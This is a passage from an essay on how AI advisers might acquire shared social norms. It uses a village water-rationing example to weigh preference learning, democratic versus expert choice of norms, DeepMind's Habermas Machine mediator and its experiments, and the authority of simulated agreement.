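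Part of this dispute is only about words. Suppose both sides ask the households which rule the village should follow, record their reasons, and let them correct their answers when the reasons turn out to be false. If both sides then use the answers in the same way, they will build the same adviser, whether they call the answers preferences or endorsements.

The dispute has practical consequences when a household regrets its agreement. A month after the meeting, a small household decides it would rather have rule A and its 20 litres. An adviser that serves current preferences has to give this change some weight immediately, while one trained on the agreement will keep telling the household to draw 14 litres until the village meets again. The defender can say that the household also preferred, at the meeting, that everyone be held to the rule. But that preference conflicts with its later one,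 and explaining why the earlier one should take priority requires a norm about keeping agreements.

The two sides also disagree about whether everyone can be wrong at once. If the barred family has come to prefer the ban, an adviser that aims to satisfy people's existing preferences makes no mistake by turning the family away. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead treat preferences as evidence of people's values, so the adviser could be wrong even though everyone is content. Edelman and colleagues give the example of slavery. A record of preferences shows that societies once accepted it and later rejected it, but not that the change was an improvement. A defender who relies on laundered preferences can call the family's preference distorted, but only by using a standard that the family's ranking doesn't contain.

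If people can be mistaken in endorsing a rule, as this reply to the defender assumes, then a rule that everyone has endorsed may still be wrong. An adviser trained on such a rule will reproduce what the village accepts more accurately than one trained on comparisons, but the training can't make the rule valid.

### Can a democratic procedure fill the gap?

If the villagers can be wrong, one option is to let experts in ethics choose the adviser's norms. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) calls this the "epistocratic" approach and compares it with democratic approaches, in which the people affected choose them.

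Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argued that crowdsourced moral judgements, learning from human feedback and constitutional AI all fall short when reasonable people disagree. According to MINT, their research group, they think these methods provide neither enough evidence that a controversial answer is right nor political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are mainly ways of training an AI to follow norms, which is separate from choosing the norms. For instance, a panel of philosophers could supply the comparisons for a reward model, and a village vote could supply the text of a constitution.

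In their account, we can't justify imposing the mixed rule by showing that it is morally correct, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and about whether there are moral truths to find. Supporters of democracy hope to justify it politically instead, on the grounds that everyone affected had a say.

Some of them argue that democracy gives better results, because people may know their own interests better than experts do and large groups can be surprisingly accurate. Condorcet's theorem shows that if each of 99 households independently has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Households that have all grown up with the ban are not judging it independently, and they may well do worse than chance. Steingrüber and Baum add that a group of experts could use the theorem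 too. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with doubts about whether moral truths exist.

Others argue that choosing an AI's norms without its users' consent can coerce those users, whatever the results. Steingrüber and Baum quote Gabriel and Keeling's warning about "unjust value imposition or even domination". They imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If you can easily buy the meat yourself or use another assistant, it coerces you no more than a vegan supermarket does. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the people who chose its norms may be coercing you.

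To make this a case for democracy, its supporters have to show four things:

- An AI's norms can coerce its users.
- This coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure could justify it.
- Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four. The claim about democratic procedure matters most for the village. Any such procedure makes moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, and some of those affected may reject them. The villagers faced the same regress when they tried to vote on how to vote. The norms everyone can accept may also be too weak to regulate an AI. If developers then add stronger norms, they are again imposing values on someone.

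Experts could also weigh each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and choose the action that does best overall. Or they could make sure that people can always choose among several AI systems with different norms.

Letting people choose between AI systems would work for shopping but not for the well, which could run dry if households followed different rules. The gap in justification is therefore hardest to avoid where everyone needs to follow the same norm.

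Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against AI monopolies. This division of labour looks sensible for the mixed rule, because an engineer can measure how fast the well refills and the households can decide what the water is for. It is much less clear who should decide about the barred family. The other 99 households would win a vote, and an expert who overruled them would have to justify it to people who think the ban is proper.

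## Can AI run or simulate the discussion that norms need?

A city of a million people can't hold a meeting the way a village of 100 households can, and even in the village a landlord may dominate the discussion. Some researchers have therefore built AI systems to mediate discussions among people. Others have suggested that an AI system could work out what people would agree to without a meeting.

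### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a mediator out of language models and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a "caucus mediator", which means that it deals with each participant in private. The participants never speak to one another. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

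1. Each person writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model takes all the opinions and drafts 16 statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, given what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats these steps to produce several winning drafts.
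5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each person writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank these too. They then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

In the well example, households could write what they might say at a meeting about children and floors, and the system could draft a statement in favour of the mixed rule.

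The voting rule is the Schulze method. It starts from head-to-head majorities, and a statement that beats every other one wins. When three options form a cycle, the method in effect overrides the smallest majority. In the village example with such a cycle, it overrides the 66 households that preferred C to A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. The method also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote.

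This rule can't create a compromise that people don't want. Suppose the 55 small households and 45 large ones rank statements purely by how much water they would get. A statement supporting rule A, equal shares per household, then beats one supporting the mixed rule by 55 to 45. The mixed rule wins only if at least six small households come to prefer it to A, perhaps because a statement written by the machine persuades them.

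### What happened when people used it

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time.

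That is a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, although participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and less likely to push the writer's own opinion. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

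Participants' positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage of a group on the minority side of an issue from the percentage on the majority side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, as it would if one person in a group of five joined the majority in about one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

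Reading other people's opinions doesn't seem to be enough to cause this convergence. In another experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their groups came no closer to agreement. But the convergence may not require AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found a similar effect in rounds where a human mediator had written the more popular statement.

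They also held an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion across the groups appeared to shift on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
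| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two rows and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses or briefing phase, unlike most citizens' assemblies and the deliberative polls, so participants could learn only from one another's opinions.

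A machine built to win approval might write statements that favor the majority. Tessler and colleagues tested this by converting each opinion and statement into numbers that represent its meaning, then estimating how much each side's opinions contributed to the statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36%. But people still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

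### Preference learning that works

The Habermas Machine is close to a direct test of whether preference learning can produce shared norms, because its core is a simulated election that combines a learned preference model with a voting rule. Tessler and colleagues turned people's rankings into pairwise comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them, as developers do when they train a chatbot. The sympathetic essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that groups endorsed.

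The design avoids two faults of ordinary reward models. It predicts a separate ranking for each person instead of fitting all the raters' answers to a single imaginary user. Its result is also provisional, because real people then rank the statements, criticise them and rank them again.

The process produces a statement that people endorse, which isn't yet a norm. A participant who agrees that the UK should raise the minimum wage has taken on no duty to the other four people in her group, and the experiment gave her no chance to break one. Tessler and colleagues surveyed people immediately before and after the session, so the results can't show whether the new positions lasted. Many of the new positions that people took in "America in One Room" did not last.

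Endorsement doesn't always mean agreement, either. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they don't fully agree with it. In the surveys after each discussion, participants reported no change in their own view 60% of the time, yet two-thirds of the time they said the group's statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. Endorsing a statement because the process was fair could help norms emerge, since the losing side in a village has to accept a rule it didn't want. But it relies on a norm that people already held, as with the household that follows rule B because the count was fair.

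### Should a mediator aim at agreement?

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but thinks that an AI that generates consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and people's practical autonomy. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads him as saying that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because people who deliberate need to be able to contest how others represent their views.

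Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine's design reflects a narrow view of what deliberation is for. Habermas thought that people who argue sincerely must be open to reaching agreement but don't have to reach it, and in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". A discussion can therefore legitimately end with the discovery that two sides can't be reconciled. The Habermas Machine always returns a winning statement, and Palomo Hernández says its designers would have to count a lack of agreement as failure.

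This is a little too strong, because a statement can describe a disagreement as well as a shared position, and participants can rate it poorly. But the designers did train the system to raise endorsement, and a vague statement can do that. All 100 households would probably approve a statement that "everyone deserves a fair share of water" without settling anything. The outside judges in Tessler and colleagues' study found the machine's statements informative, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that larger groups might get short, bland ones.

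Palomo Hernández also objects to how the designers chose the questions. A language model generated them from the designers' examples, and the designers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. He thinks a democratic public should control its own agenda and be free to question anything, including the procedure. He accepts that this isn't really a fault of the machine, since a group could bring its own questions. At the well, it would matter a great deal who chose the question, because "How should the 99 households share the water?" leaves out the barred family from the start.

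His charge that the machine is utilitarian is weaker. He bases it on a 2022 version that picked the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. The later machine compares rankings and does not add up how strongly people approve.

His most serious objection is that the machine treats people's preferences as formed outside the process. Participants write and rank alone, and nobody has to defend an opinion. Reber (2025) makes a similar complaint in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, arguing that most AI-assisted platforms offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools".

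### What the participants did themselves

The best reply to these critics is that the reasons came from people. Participants wrote the opinions, criticised the drafts and chose the winners, and the software only drafted and counted. Their criticisms also made a difference. When Tessler and colleagues had 245 people write critiques and then rank revised statements produced with and without those critiques, people ranked the statements that used their critiques higher. In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

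*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* adds that surveyed participants felt they had influenced the outcome most of the time and almost never felt unwanted pressure to take a particular view. A tenant who is afraid to contradict her landlord at a village meeting might well write more honestly to a machine that doesn't reveal her name.

This answers the claim that participants were mere raw material, but it doesn't fully answer the claim that they weren't deliberating. If a small household says at a meeting that it needs water for its floor, a neighbour can ask why it doesn't use the stream, and the household has to reply. If it writes the same thing to the Habermas Machine, it gets back a revised statement. The new wording may accommodate its objection, but nobody has accepted the objection or explained why it fails. The household also can't tell whether its neighbours were persuaded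 or the software produced wording that both sides could tolerate.

That difference matters for acceptance. When someone overdraws, the villagers who argued their way to the mixed rule can remind each other of what they said. On Gilbert's account, they would also need to express openly to one another that they are ready to be bound. People who have each approved a text in private haven't done that, though they could do it later by meeting to adopt it.

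Zaghouani proposes some fixes. The system would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, and test each link by deleting the contribution, regenerating the clause and checking whether it changes. It would also have to name any unresolved conflicts. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresents them, and nothing would be final until people ratified it. These proposals would make the process easier to contest, but so far they are a plan for experiments.

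None of them would help much if the participants shared a prejudice. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts and may produce harmful statements from harmful opinions. If the 99 households used it to discuss the ban on the despised family, it would probably write a clear and popular statement in favour of the ban.

### From five people to a village

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five, but they think the method could scale to hundreds of people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests doing this in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and for each table, the system would look for a statement its members could endorse. It would then look for common ground among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. People could check the statements at each stage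 for views that nobody had expressed, which would be easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions.

Splitting the discussion into stages can also distort the result. Suppose the village's 100 households sit at ten tables of ten, and each table and the final stage decide by majority. A rule could then pass with the support of only six households at each of six tables, so 36 of the 100 could impose it on the rest. A system that gives extra weight to minorities would do better, but the barred family would sit at only one table, and the others would see its objection only if that table's summary included it.

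Another approach is to ask the public for principles that an AI system should follow, rather than for opinions on a policy, and to train the system on them. The essay on AI mediation cites Collective Constitutional AI (Huang et al., 2024) as an example of implementing democratically derived principles. A constitution written this way has a better claim to public support than one that a company's staff wrote alone. Like moral graph elicitation, though, the method asks a sample of people to choose rules for a system that will also affect everyone outside the sample. Developers can at most predict that those people would have chosen similarly.

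### Agreements that nobody has made

Steps 3 and 4 of the Habermas Machine already simulate a vote. One could drop the real votes and let the simulation decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a similar suggestion, that developers might simulate a negotiation. Levine and colleagues (2026) develop a related idea, resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system would try to act on norms that the people it affects would agree to. Since the system lacks the resources to work this out in full for every decision, it would use approximations and put more effort into decisions where more is at stake.

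Suppose a quick guess about what the villagers would accept is wrong 20% of the time, while a careful simulation of their objections is wrong 5% of the time. The simulation then prevents 15 mistakes in every 100 decisions. A guess is good enough for deciding whether Joan may borrow a neighbour's bucket for an hour, because a mistake would do little harm. But if the village is deciding how to ration the well, the same 15 mistakes could leave people without water, so the adviser should run the simulation or ask the village to meet.

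This is an appealing account of how a sensible person behaves, since a question about a bucket doesn't need a meeting. But the system has to judge how high the stakes are before it decides how hard to think, and that can itself be a moral question. An adviser that measured the stakes by how much the villagers complained would treat the ban on the despised family as settled, because almost nobody complains about it. It would then take the shortcut and apply the customary rule, even though the family are the people who most need someone to question it.

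Henselmans and colleagues call Levine and colleagues' proposal a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, because the system anticipates the counterarguments of the people affected. Habermas wanted the "hard" version, in which those people actually argue. Henselmans and colleagues note that the two versions can be combined. A developer could use a simulation to prepare for a real meeting.

How well the soft version works depends on the simulation. Henselmans and colleagues cite Flechtner (2026), who found that current language models still fall short of the standards for both deliberation and representation when they simulate discussion of ethically contested questions. Poor representation is the more worrying failure here, because a simulated villager with the wrong views will raise someone else's objections. If the views are right, the simulated villager may still raise the right objection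 despite arguing badly.

Predicting unanimous agreement is also much harder than predicting a majority. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 households would accept a rule, and its errors are independent. If it has 99% accuracy for each household, it will be right about all of them only 37% of the time, and with 95% accuracy, less than 1% of the time. A few errors seldom change the result of a vote, but they matter a lot if a norm has to be acceptable to everyone, because one household with a good objection is enough to defeat it.

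The errors are unlikely to be random either. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that reward models may misjudge people who come from underrepresented groups, write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. The barred family could easily fit all three descriptions. The essay recommends showing participants what the model predicts about them so that they can correct it. This is a good safeguard, but it requires asking the people whose views are being predicted.

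### A forecast or a source of authority?

Even a perfect prediction of what people would agree to wouldn't explain why anyone should obey it. Suppose the village adviser tells Joan that if the households had met, she would have agreed to a limit of 14 litres. Joan can believe the adviser and still reply that they didn't meet and she didn't agree. If she had promised to keep to the limit, her neighbours could hold her to it, but a prediction that she would have promised doesn't commit her to anything.

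People sometimes act on predicted consent. Suppose a villager finds a stranger collapsed beside the well and gives him water from a neighbour's bucket because she is sure the neighbour would agree. That seems right when there is no time to ask. But her prediction only stands in for the neighbour's answer until he can give it. If he later objects, she can't tell him that he consented because she predicted he would. She can still say that the stranger would have died without the water, which is a good reason for taking it whether or not her prediction was correct.

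A contractualist can answer that hypothetical agreement was never supposed to work like a promise. Scanlon's test, for example, depends on how good people's objections are. This is a better defence, but it gives the simulation a smaller role. If the limit binds Joan because she has no reasonable objection to it, the simulated Joan's consent adds nothing. The simulation is useful only for finding objections that people would otherwise have missed.

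A simulated agreement can be very useful as a forecast. The villagers could run one before a meeting, and might learn that floors matter to small households or rule out proposals that nobody would accept. If the pump breaks at midnight, they could let the adviser act on its forecast and review the decision in the morning. They can also check the forecasts by asking people, and stop relying on them if they keep being wrong. People not yet born can't be asked, so somebody has to guess their interests anyway, and a careful simulation may do this better than a neighbour whose own water supply is at stake.

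That check is lost if the prediction itself makes the rule binding. A household that objects is then merely contradicting its own predicted consent, and the village has no reason to hold the meeting where it could object. After three generations of exclusion, an accurate model might well predict that the barred family would accept the ban. The other 99 households could then cite the family's agreement without having asked for it.
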